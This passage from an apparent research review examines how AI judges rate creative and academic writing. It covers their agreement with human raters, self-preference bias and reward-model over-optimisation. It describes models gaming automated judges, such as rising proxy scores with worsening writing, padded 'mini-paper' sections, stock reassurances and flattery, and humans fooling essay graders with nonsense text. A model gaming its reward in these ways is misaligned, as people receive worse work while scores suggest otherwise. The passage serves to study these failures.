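The larger categories show real differences. All 14 AI judges scored above 50% on Chinese fiction and below 50% on Chinese promotional writing, where the percentages imply more than 100 pairs. On promotional writing, o3 scored only 28.0%. Guessing would almost never produce so low a score, so o3 must have favoured something the annotators disliked. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 62.7% in Chinese, but it scored 80.2% on fiction and 44.9% on promotional writing.

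In English, by contrast, 12 of the 14 judges scored above 50% on promotional writing. On English scripts, 13 of the 14 scored below 50%, although that category had only about 23 pairs. A developer choosing an AI judge for advertising copy in one language can't rely on its score for fiction, or even its score for advertising copy in another language.

### Why the tests give such different answers

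Different groups of people can give reliable ratings that measure different things. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 news summaries that both experts and crowd workers rated for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. One AI judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the three experts' ratings and 0.04 with the five crowd workers' ratings.

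The crowd workers' ratings weren't random, since one worker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four. The experts' average predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the AI judge did. Making the judge 64 times as large raised its correlation with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55 but left its correlation with the crowd near zero.

Narayanan found that the crowd's ratings depended partly on which article a summary covered but hardly at all on which system had written it, while the experts' ratings did differ between systems. Someone who had only the crowd's labels would have wrongly concluded that the judge was useless for comparing summarisers, because the fault lay in the labels. We can't tell from the study why the groups differed. The experts rated in two rounds and saw one another's scores before the second, while the crowd workers rated once, so the procedure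 may matter as much as the expertise.

LitBench's votes and WritingPreferenceBench's labels could differ in a similar way, because Reddit users reward entertainment, while WritingPreferenceBench's trained annotators followed a rubric about originality and style. The reward model trained on editors' changes did well on several sets of expert labels but was close to chance on LMArena votes, which also suggests that accuracy in predicting one group's preferences doesn't carry over to another's.

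Agreement also depends on who wrote the texts. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then used a LitBench reward model to pick the highest- and lowest-scoring story for each prompt. Crowd workers chose the highest-scoring story 57% of the time and the lowest-scoring 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had reached 73% on the human-written stories, was at chance on these.

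The reward model's advantage is small, given that the best and worst of 64 stories should be much easier to tell apart than two stories picked at random. Stories by one or two models may differ less than stories by thousands of Reddit users. But the labels also changed, from Reddit votes to crowd workers' choices, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of authorship.

The third difference is that WritingPreferenceBench removed texts with serious errors and LitBench didn't. But error detection probably isn't the main reason scores are higher on LitBench, because grammatical mistakes and incoherence didn't generally distinguish the losing stories in the 50 pairs that Fein and colleagues read. The other tests vary more in how well a model could score just by detecting errors or AI-written text.

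Asking for separate ratings of each story, instead of comparisons between pairs, can also lower agreement. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) took 100 human-written stories from a collection drawn from the same Reddit forum as LitBench. People and an AI judge rated each story separately on 11 qualities. The rank correlation between their ratings was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. The highest was 0.31, for elaboration, which is closely related to length and detail.

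If no ratings were tied, a rank correlation of 0.23 would mean that people and the judge agreed about 62% of the time on which of two stories was more creative. But there must have been many ties, because the judge gave the human-written stories an average of 4.9 out of 5 for creativity. A judge that gives nearly every story top marks can't separate good stories from very good ones, even if it could have picked the better one in a side-by-side comparison.

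### Does reasoning before the verdict help?

The evidence on whether reasoning helps reward models seems contradictory. In LitBench, a reward model that wrote out its reasoning before choosing scored 72%, compared with 78% for one that only answered A or B. In *Beyond Correctness*, the best result by far came from a reward model that reasoned first.

The LitBench experiment is the cleaner comparison, because both reward models were trained on the same stories and votes. The RM-R1 models differ from the direct-scoring models in their training data and methods as well as in their use of reasoning. In English, two of the three RM-R1 models did no better than the best direct-scoring model, which reached 62.6%.

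Reasoning does little to improve the accuracy of untrained judges. *Beyond Correctness* reports a correlation of 0.08 between a judge's reasoning ability and its accuracy. Turning on reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's score on the LongJudgeBench creative pairs by 2.3 points, well within the margin of error.

How a model learns to reason appears to matter more than whether it reasons. The LitBench model learned by copying explanations written by GPT-4.1. Raychev and colleagues compared this kind of training with reinforcement learning, using LitBench stories and a small judge with 4 billion parameters. In reinforcement learning, the judge writes its own reasoning and earns a reward for a correct verdict.

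| Training of the 4-billion-parameter judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60.0% |
| Copying a larger model's reasoning | 64.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on the verdict | 83.2% |

A plausible explanation is that copying teaches a judge to produce text that looks like literary analysis, whether or not it leads to the right answer. Reinforcement learning instead favours reasoning that ends in a correct verdict. Judges trained to reason with reinforcement learning were also more accurate than judges trained to answer directly, at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two groups' training methods differed, so this advantage may not come from reasoning alone.

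The 83.2% isn't a rate of agreement with people. The correct answers came from Raychev and colleagues' larger judge, the one that matched Reddit votes on 79% of pairs. If the two judges' mistakes were unrelated, the small judge would match the votes on about 69% of pairs:

0.832 × 0.79 + 0.168 × 0.21 ≈ 0.69

The first term covers pairs on which both steps are right, and the second covers pairs on which two mistakes cancel out. The true figure could be higher or lower, depending on which pairs each judge gets wrong.

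In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe another weakness of rewarding only the verdict. Mathematical problems have so many possible answers that bad reasoning seldom leads to the right one. A judge comparing two stories has only two possible answers, so worthless reasoning will still lead to the right one half the time, and training will then reinforce it. For example, a judge might praise the dialogue in a story that has none and still choose the story readers preferred.

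An agreement rate measures only how often a judge's verdicts match people's, not whether its reasoning covered the points that mattered. Li and colleagues therefore trained a second model on a small set of human critiques to check the reasoning. A judge earned extra reward for a sound critique, but only if its verdict was also correct. They report that this improved accuracy on all seven of their tests, including LitBench and the LMArena pairs from the Writing Quality Benchmark.

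### A story-writing benchmark graded by AI

Some public rankings of models' writing rely on AI judges alone. Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* page describes one, a benchmark in which each model wrote 500 stories of about 400 to 500 words. Every story had to include ten assigned elements, such as a character, an object, a setting and a motivation. Seven AI judges answered 16 questions about each story, and a model's score was its average rating on a scale from 0 to 10.

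Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, stopped updating its copy of the results after the leaderboard of 8 August 2025, which covered 50 models, because the benchmark changed its scoring. AI judges now compare stories in pairs, and a statistical model turns their choices into ratings that average zero. A model's rating therefore depends on which other models are included.

If the pool contains only models A and B, and A is one point stronger than B, A's rating is +0.5 and B's is −0.5. If model C joins and is one point stronger than A, the ratings become +1 for C, 0 for A and −1 for B. A's rating has fallen by half a point although its stories are the same.

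Such ratings work well for ranking the models in a pool, but Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities combines many benchmarks and needs scores on a fixed scale. If the index mixed the two kinds of score, a change of competitors would look like a change in ability. The reason for the freeze was therefore the difference in scales, not any finding that the AI judges disagreed with readers. Epoch AI also labels the benchmark "Flawed".

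## Do AI judges favour prose written by AI?

AI judges often rate AI prose above human prose, even when a different company's model wrote it. In an extreme case, GPT-4o nearly always chose the AI text in the Synthetic Mirror pairs. Training with such a judge would reward a model for the habits it already has.

AI prose is sometimes better than human prose, so an AI judge that prefers it may be right. To demonstrate bias, researchers have to show that careful readers wouldn't share the judge's preference, and few experiments do this.

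### Replacing a section of a published paper

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, tested AI judges on academic writing. The researchers took published computer-science papers and removed the abstract, introduction, related work or conclusion from each. A model read the rest of the paper and wrote a replacement of about the same length. An AI judge then read the paper with both versions of the section, reasoned step by step and chose the better one. In the prompt, the researchers instructed the judge not to assume that either version was the original.

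Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 each served as writer and judge. Each judge compared the model's version with the human original in both orders, and a version won only if the judge chose it both times. The model's version won 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. Each judge also preferred the other model's versions to the human originals, so a preference for its own output can't be the whole explanation.

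The test was small. The researchers set aside 13 papers for testing, with 52 sections in total, and the percentages match 33 and 44 wins out of 52. That gives a margin of error of 10 to 13 points.

Rubrics made the result more extreme. GPT-5.6 wrote a prompt for generating rubrics, which produced four to six weighted criteria for each missing section. A judge scored both versions from 0 to 10 on each criterion, and a program combined the scores. The model's version came out ahead every time. Length doesn't explain this, because the writers had a word limit and the program deducted points for missing it. (In early trials without a limit, models wrote sections two or three times as long as the originals and scored higher for it.)

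Li and colleagues blame the kind of criteria in such rubrics. The prompt for their basic rubric asked for the specific claims, methods and results that a good version of the section must convey, which produced long checklists of the paper's contents. A model can satisfy a checklist by packing material from the whole paper into one section, which the researchers call a "mini-paper". A human author leaves much of that material out of the introduction because it belongs later, and each omission counts as a fault under the rubric.

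Here is an invented example for an introduction, with four criteria of equal weight.

| Criterion | Human original | Model's version |
|---|---|---|
| Explains the problem | 9 | 7 |
| Relates it to earlier work | 9 | 7 |
| Describes the design of the method | 2 | 8 |
| Gives the main numerical results | 2 | 8 |
| Average | 5.5 | 7.5 |

The human-written original is better at everything an introduction needs to do, but it scores two points lower because it leaves the design and the results for later. The measured gaps were larger. In one run, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 wrote the rubrics, wrote its own sections and scored both sets, giving the human sections an average of 3.4 out of 10 and its own 7.6. Rubrics that rewarded selectivity later reversed this ranking. That fits the explanation that the earlier rubrics favoured sections that included more material, though the researchers had searched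 for rubrics that would reverse the ranking.

The diagnosis applies less directly to the simple comparisons, where the judge had no checklist. But the judge was told to consider "substance", and a judge that counts facts as substance would favour the mini-paper there too.

The larger uncertainty is whether the originals were better. The test used the 13 papers that Muse Spark 1.1 had rated highest for writing quality out of 400, so the human sections lost even though an AI judge had picked their papers for the writing. But no person had picked the papers, and the study's human readers compared sections by two models without comparing either with the original. The experiment is good evidence that the judges prefer the models' sections, but much weaker evidence that this preference is wrong.

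People have objected to similar overcrowding in other work by a model. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.1 to design a graphic and gave it many examples of Epoch AI's style. The model crammed in so much information that the chart no longer communicated effectively, while a human designer made a clean, simple one. A checklist of facts would have given the cluttered version a higher score. However, one chart is weak evidence about prose, and it shows what a model produces rather than what it would prefer as a judge.

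### Stories rated by people and by a model

Tutone and colleagues compared people's ratings of stories with an AI judge's. They used the 100 human-written Reddit stories described earlier and 100 AI-written stories, 20 from each of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The judge was Llama 3.3 70B, which had written none of the stories. The judge and the 115 participants rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities, seven of which are in the table, without being told who had written each story.

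| Quality | People, human stories | People, AI stories | AI judge, human stories | AI judge, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Usefulness | 3.03 | 3.12 | 3.53 | 4.07 |
| Overall creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
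| Average of all 11 | 3.15 | 3.30 | 4.49 | 4.89 |

People found the AI and human stories largely indistinguishable. They scored the AI stories statistically significantly higher only on authenticity and elaboration, and with 11 comparisons one such result could easily be chance. The AI judge scored the AI stories significantly higher on all 11 qualities, and gave every AI story full marks on six of them, including originality and creativity.

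The judge and the human raters differed less than the significance tests suggest. People's average ratings also favoured the AI stories on ten of the 11 qualities, so the judge mostly exaggerated a small difference already present in people's ratings. The average gap was 0.40 points in the judge's ratings and 0.14 in people's. For overall creativity, the gaps were almost the same, at 0.10 and 0.11. The judge's creativity gap was statistically significant because its scores barely varied, and the gap couldn't have been much larger because the human stories already averaged 4.9.

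The human ratings also have weaknesses. Each story received only about two ratings, so the study could easily have missed a difference of 0.2 points. More than 90% of the participants were native Italian speakers, who could choose to read the stories in Italian. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories, so some participants read them in an AI's wording, which may have hidden a difference in style between the human and AI writing.

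The judge also seemed to use a different standard for creativity. People's creativity ratings correlated most closely with novelty, originality, surprise, value, effectiveness and authenticity, while the judge's correlated most closely with elaboration (richness of detail) and not at all with surprise. Meta's judges may also have been favouring detail when they preferred sections that included more of the paper.

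### Why a judge might prefer AI prose

One proposed cause is that a model recognises its own writing and favours it. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) cites Panickssery and colleagues, who found in 2024 that self-preference grew with a model's ability to recognise its own text. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) asked nine judges whether they had written each answer. The judges favoured their own answers more strongly when they recognised them, with self-preference on programming tasks reaching 1.88 on a measure where 1 means none. This doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference, because a judge may be more likely to claim an answer it already rates highly.

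Changing only the label on a text gives better evidence about cause, since the quality stays the same. In the experiment on labels, judges' scores for their own output averaged 5.16 when it was correctly labelled as theirs and 4.60 when it was falsely labelled as coming from another source. Beliefs about authorship can therefore change a score. But in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which tested judges on medical answers, revealing who wrote each answer reduced self-preference by about 8%. Most of the self-preference was present without any names, so hiding them is a weak safeguard.

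Another possibility is that judges favour text they find predictable. The usual measure is perplexity, which rises as a model finds a text harder to predict:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln P(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens) )

Here N is the number of tokens, and P is the probability the model gave each token before seeing it. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A model tends to write text to which it assigns high probability, so a model that prefers low-perplexity text would favour its own prose even without recognising it as its own. It would also favour prose by other models that had learned similar patterns.

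Tutone and colleagues found some support for this. Stories with lower perplexity for the judge tended to get higher scores on all 11 qualities. The link was weak for surprise and creativity but moderate for originality and novelty. The judge therefore tended to rate a story as more original when its wording was easier to predict. The pattern also appeared among the human stories alone, so it doesn't come only from AI stories being both more predictable and more highly rated. People showed the same tendency, but weakly, which is consistent with the theory of typicality bias.

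Predictability doesn't fully explain self-preference. In the rubric study, among the quarter of answers most predictable to a given judge, self-preference was still 1.48 on programming tasks, though only 1.03 on health questions. In one experiment in the labelling study, judges rated selections instead of written text, so style couldn't reveal which model had made them. A model's own selections should still have been the most familiar to it, yet self-preference was no longer significant once the study controlled for the quality of the selections and the severity of each judge.

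The remaining explanation is that models acquire similar tastes from similar training. They learn from overlapping text, and their developers then train them on the preferences of similar raters or of other models. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's page for *llm evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* suggests that a judge evaluating a subjective answer implicitly answers the question itself and compares the results. Two copies of one model would tend to give the same answer, so each would tend to approve of the other's. In fiction, a model that would end a family quarrel with a reconciliation may favour that ending when another model writes it.

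The results on paper sections and stories fit this explanation best, because those judges favoured text they hadn't written. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) also cites evidence that judges favour models that behave like themselves. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) had models with different trained characters rate the same stories. A judge's character changed its scores, but judges favoured stories from their own character or model family only slightly. A taste shared by most models would fit this result, because it would raise the scores of stories from every family.

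Using several AI judges won't remove a preference they all share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) notes that averaging several judges, checking whether they agree and swapping the order of texts reduce the differences between judges but not their common biases. For example, AI judges' ratings of a model's wordiness correlated at 0.87 with the length of its answers, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. A panel of such judges would agree closely on wordiness, but their ratings would still be closer to a word count than to what readers notice.

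More capable models aren't necessarily fairer judges either. A study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, reported in Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), found that greater capability didn't reduce a model's preference for its own output and could increase it. One exception is o3, which chose the human text far more often than GPT-4o did on the Synthetic Mirror pairs. But Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, both newer than o3, still preferred AI versions of paper sections.

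### Could the judges be right?

Some human readers also prefer AI prose. Chakrabarty and colleagues found this preference among lay readers, and among experts once the models had been fine-tuned. An AI judge that ranks such prose higher may therefore be responding to a real advantage.

This is a serious objection to the test on academic papers. Researchers know their subjects but often write awkwardly, and a model given the rest of the paper may well write a clearer section. Whether it is better to leave something out also depends on the reader. Someone who reads only the abstract may want the numerical results, even though anyone who reads the whole paper will see them again.

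A judge can agree with readers about which group of texts is better without assessing the writing. One that always chose the AI text would agree with Chakrabarty's lay readers on about 57% of the choices involving prompted AI, but with the experts on only 27%. It would be wrong about every pair in which the human text was better. The lay readers' preference makes it defensible to rank AI text higher overall for a lay audience, but not to choose it in every pair.

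### Separating bias from quality

A judge's win rate for its own texts can't show whether it is biased. As *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) explains, a strong model may choose its own answer because it is biased or because its answer is better. A better test has several judges and human readers score the same texts. The scores below are invented.

| Judge | Text by model A | Text by model B | Text by a person |
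|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Model B | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Human readers | 6 | 5 | 6 |

Model A scores its own text two points above the person's, while human readers rate the two equally. Model A gives its own text 8, and model B gives that text 7. Both models give the person's text the same score, so model A doesn't simply score all texts higher, and its extra point is self-preference. The other point is a preference for AI prose that both models share, since model B didn't write model A's text but still rates it a point above the person's. Human readers rate model A's writing one point above model B's, so part of model A's preference for itself over model B is justified.

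*The Judge Is Not Impartial* uses the first of these comparisons. It measures how much higher a judge ranks its own answer than a panel of outside judges ranks the same answer. Every judge favoured itself, even after corrections for the order of the answers and for generous scoring. But when the outside judges are also AI models, this comparison can detect only a judge's particular preference for its own answers. It can't detect a taste that all the AI judges share, because that taste affects all of their scores.

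This distinction may explain why rubrics appear to matter in one study but not in another. Removing the rubric didn't weaken self-preference on medical answers, whereas Meta's revised rubrics reversed the ranking of human and AI sections. Different criteria could plausibly correct a shared preference for coverage without changing each model's preference for its own answers.

Tests can show whether code works, which makes them a firmer standard than a panel's ratings. A judge that passes its own broken program and fails a rival's working one has made an error, whatever its taste. For prose, the standard has to come from readers, so the measured bias depends on whose ratings are used. If lay readers scored both AI texts one point higher, the calculation would no longer show the models' shared preference for AI prose as bias. With expert readers, that part of the bias might double.

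Researchers could also test the coverage explanation by editing human text. They would replace some sentences in a paper's introduction with results and technical details from later in the paper, keeping the length the same. If AI judges preferred the edited version and expert readers preferred the original, authorship couldn't explain the difference, because the same person would have written most of both versions.

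Such a test would also be more relevant to training than one that compares human writing with AI writing. During reinforcement learning, every text the judge scores comes from the same model, so giving each one an extra point for being AI prose would do no harm, because the differences between scores would stay the same. A preference for coverage or predictable wording would change those differences, since some of the model's texts will have more of these qualities than others, and training will favour those texts.

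## What happens when a model is trained to please an automated judge?

Training a model against an automated judge usually improves its writing at first. If the training goes on too long, the scores keep rising while the writing gets worse, which is called over-optimisation. Testing companies met this problem long before language models existed, when they began grading students' essays by computer.

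### Essays written to fool a grading program

Ellis Page of the University of Connecticut built the first essay-scoring program, Project Essay Grade, in the mid-1960s. Computers could not measure whether a student had chosen apt words, so the program counted features that tend to accompany good writing. Page called a quality that teachers care about a "trin", from "intrinsic", and its countable stand-in a "prox", from "approximation". For apt word choice, the prox was the share of the essay's words that were not on a list of common words.

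Page's *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* describes a trial on 272 essays by American high-school students, each graded by at least four teachers. The program measured 30 features of each essay, which Page called proxes, and combined them into one grade. Average word length correlated with the teachers' grades at 0.51, the number of commas at 0.34 and the length of the essay at 0.32. Page then fitted the program to half of the essays and had it grade the other half. The grades from any two of the five judges (four teachers and the computer) correlated at between 0.44 and 0.61. Page headed the table of these correlations "Which One is the Computer?", and readers can't tell from it which judge was the computer.

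The program did well even on creativity. Thirty-two English teachers rated another set of essays on five traits, and the same 30 proxes were used to predict their ratings. After correcting for disagreement among the teachers, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.78 for creativity, the same as for ideas and higher than for mechanics. But Page acknowledged that the program largely ignored word order. Shuffling an essay's sentences would have left nearly every count unchanged, though teachers would have given the shuffled essay a lower grade.

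ETS, the company behind Diederich's study, later developed e-rater, which scores essays for tests such as the GRE, an entrance exam for American graduate schools. It also adds up measurements of features such as rare vocabulary, varied sentences and grammatical errors. Burstein and Chodorow's *Automated Essay Scoring for Nonnative English Speakers* reports average agreement of about 92%, both between two human readers and between a reader and e-rater. *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine for the GRE* reports that, on one type of GRE essay, e-rater's scores correlated better with a human reader's than two readers' scores did with each other.

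These figures come from students who were trying to write well. In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) asked experts in writing, linguistics and computing to write essays that e-rater would score too high or too low. NCTE, an American association of English teachers, summarises the results in its statement against machine scoring, *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*. Human readers came within a point of each other on 92% of these essays, but e-rater came within a point of the readers on only 65%. Some essays that repeated whole paragraphs received a 6, the top score. In a 2014 chapter with the same title, Powers, Burstein and colleagues report that ETS has since updated e-rater to flag such repetition and send the essay to a human reader.

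Les Perelman of MIT and three undergraduates then automated the deception with the BABEL Generator, which takes up to three keywords and produces nonsense full of long, rare words. One essay that earned the top score of 6 included the line "theatre constitutes both a generous atelier and a scrofulous contradiction". *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) reports that 16 of 38 such essays received a 6 and none scored below 4. Fourteen of those 16 were 950 to 999 words long, just under the limit.

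ETS confirmed the weakness on a much larger scale. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, generated 106,239 BABEL essays, and e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5. A newer version of e-rater with extra measures of grammar and coherence scored many of them lower, but still far too high. They then trained a detector that separated BABEL essays from students' essays without error in their test. It flagged fewer than 100 of about 435,000 real exam essays.

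The detector used the same measurements that e-rater used for scoring. The vocabulary of the BABEL essays was so unusual that its range didn't overlap with that of the students' essays. E-rater's measurements were therefore enough to reject the nonsense, but its scoring formula added up the points no matter how abnormal the values were.

Perelman objects that the detector addresses a problem that doesn't exist, since no student can run BABEL in an exam room. But students can memorise rare words and pad their paragraphs, and he doubts that the detector would catch them. Some may already do something similar. E-rater scored certain essays from China up to 0.6 standard deviations higher than human readers did. Perelman quotes ETS researchers who suggested that one reason may be that students at coaching schools memorise long passages.

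Perelman compares e-rater's measurements to shelves of books in a house. Shelves of books usually indicate that the owner reads, but an interior decorator can buy books by the foot. Similarly, long words are a useful sign of a good essay only until people start using them to raise their scores. Reinforcement learning creates the same problem because it constantly pushes a model toward whatever raises the judge's score.

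### The over-optimisation curve

A modern reward model is much harder to fool than a formula that counts commas, but it can still be fooled. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the true quality of a model's answers changes as their reward-model scores rise. Using human judges would have taken too many comparisons, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained much smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model's answers for a small reward model's score, the proxy reward, and checked them against the gold model's score, the true reward.

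The experiments used two optimisation methods, best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to a prompt and the reward model picks one. Only reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. With both methods, the true reward rose to a peak and then fell, while the proxy reward kept climbing.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, the distance from the starting model that the drift penalty also uses. The true reward R, set to 0 at the start, closely followed these formulas:

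best of n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here log is the natural logarithm. The coefficient α reflects how fast the answers improve at first, and β how strongly the reward model's errors eat into the gains. For best-of-n sampling, the distance depends only on n:

d² = log n − (n − 1)/n

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. The true reward peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero:

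d = α / 2β = 1 / 0.5 = 2

R = 2 × (1 − 0.25 × 2) = 1

A distance of 2 means that d² is 4, which corresponds to about 147 answers.

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance (d) | True reward (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, choosing from 60,000 answers gives a worse result than choosing from 16. The coefficients are invented, but Gao and colleagues did test with as many as 60,000 answers. They settled on the formula after seeing results only up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

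For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak comes at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α at 1 and β at 0.5, that is a distance of about 2.7 and a true reward of about 1.36. At a distance of about 7.4, the gain is gone, and any further training leaves the model worse than it was at the start. (Distances aren't comparable between the two methods, because reinforcement learning moves a model much further for the same improvement.)

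Simple random error in the reward model can't produce this fall. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves. Picking a high-scoring answer then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. On average, quality makes up this share of the extra score:

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If the noise has half the variance of quality, the share is two-thirds, so an answer that scores 3 points above average is really about 2 points better. A higher score still indicates a better answer. The true reward falls only if the noise has an unusual distribution or the reward model makes systematic errors that matter more as scores become extreme, as E-rater did by giving credit for rare words.

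Larger reward models and more labels raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. The size of the model being trained made little difference to where the peak came. The drift penalty did no more for the true reward than stopping the training early, though Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings.

Developers can't use the formula alone to decide how many labels to buy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the number of labels but found no explicit law for its effect. Someone also has to measure true quality during optimization to find its peak, because the proxy reward rises both before and after that point.

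Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that train the writer model directly on preference pairs, without fitting a separate reward model first. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the measure of true quality and found that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too. Correcting for length didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Both studies used a model in place of human readers, but Stiennon and colleagues had already seen real raters' preferences rise and fall in the same way.

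### Where AI feedback worked

Training that stops before the peak can still bring large gains, and people checked for those gains in the early experiments with AI feedback. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, the AI supplied only the labels for harm, and people still supplied those for helpfulness. Crowd workers found the resulting models less harmful than equally helpful models trained entirely on human preferences. But too much training led some models to add stock reassurance to most of their replies to hostile prompts, such as telling users they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

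In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee and colleagues compared a model trained on AI labels with one trained on human labels, which cost about ten times as much. Human raters preferred the first model's summaries to those of a model trained only by imitation 71% of the time, and the second model's 73% of the time. When raters compared the two models with each other, they had no preference. This is good evidence that AI labels could replace human ones for summarising short posts. However, readers of these summaries mostly want the main points, so a preference for covering them does little harm in this task.

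Rubrics extended AI feedback to longer and more specialised answers. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a model reads a question and a reference answer, then writes a checklist for grading new answers. Each criterion is labelled Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. The method was developed for medicine and science, where an omitted safety warning is a clear fault. In the final test, an AI model judged the medical answers against criteria written by doctors. The instructions for writing the checklist label "nice-to-have style" as Optional, which is reasonable for a medical answer but would not suit a short story.

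*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, argues that when no verifiable reward exists, breaking quality into separate criteria makes it feasible to check. It also describes work that used verifiable rewards for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions. Using both worked better than using either alone.

Moonshot AI used rubrics differently to train Kimi K2, the model whose creative writing users praised. Kimi K2 wrote several answers to a prompt, then acted as its own critic and compared them in pairs against written rubrics. Moonshot also kept training the critic on tasks with verifiable rewards, so that its judgement would improve along with the model. To prevent easy wins, two rules barred answers from opening with praise for the user or their question and from explaining why they were good. Moonshot warns in its technical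 report that the rubrics may still favour answers that sound confident when the question calls for doubt.

Visitors to LMArena voted on Kimi K2's answers and ranked it first among open models in July 2025. But the votes covered all kinds of requests and reflected the whole training process, so they don't measure how much the self-critique improved its prose.

### Training runs aimed at writing

Several projects have applied these methods to writing. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) trained a model to produce very long texts without examples to imitate, using separate reward models for length, quality and formatting. The model beat leading reasoning models and models trained by imitation on two benchmarks scored by AI judges, and it also did better in human evaluations. These results make *LongWriter-Zero* the best supported of these projects. Some of the gain may have come from following length instructions,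 which a program can check, rather than from better prose.

In *Writing-Zero* (2025), the model writes a group of texts for one prompt, one of them serves as a temporary reference, and a judge model decides whether each of the others is better. The project aimed to avoid padding and needless explanation, two habits that ordinary reward models had encouraged, and it reports more resistance to them. Its tests include WritingBench, which a model grades. The general criteria in one of its scoring prompts cover following instructions, usefulness, relevance and harmlessness, so a dull story could get full marks on all of them.

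Other projects have put more work into the judge's criteria:

- In *UniCreative* (2026), a critic model writes five criteria for each request. It considers plot and character for a novel, but concise language and emotional impact for a slogan.
- In *Writer-R1* (2026), a judge works through a rubric item by item and must comment on both strengths and possible improvements.
- In *Writing-RL* (2025), an AI judge scores creative writing on several measures from 0 to 20, where 20 is "a masterpiece". Its instructions tell it to ignore any comments that the writer model adds after the end of the piece.

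Better criteria may well help, but a model applies them in all three cases. If that model shares a bias with the AI judge that tests the result, such as favouring detail, the test will show an improvement that readers wouldn't notice.

### Judges that reason

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether judges that reason before scoring are safer to train against. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a model instead of people as the gold standard. This model, OpenAI's open gpt-oss-120b, gave answers to a wide range of requests a score from 0 to 9. Smaller Qwen3 models then learned to reproduce those scores.

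The researchers trained some of these judges to output only a score. They trained the main reasoning judges first to copy the gold standard's written reasoning and score, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the gold standard's. They then trained three small writer models against the judges for up to 1,200 steps. Throughout this training, both the training judge and the gold standard scored the writers' answers to 1,000 new requests.

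The table shows how well each judge agreed with the gold standard before training, and what happened in training. It gives agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

| Judge | Agreement beforehand | Gold-standard score of the writer models by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, score only | 87.8 | Fell after an early peak |
| The same, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell after an early peak |
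| 8 billion, reasoning without copying | 86.0 | Stayed low or fell |
| 4 billion, copied reasoning | 85.9 | Rose to a very high level |
| 8 billion, copied reasoning | 89.3 | Rose to a very high level |

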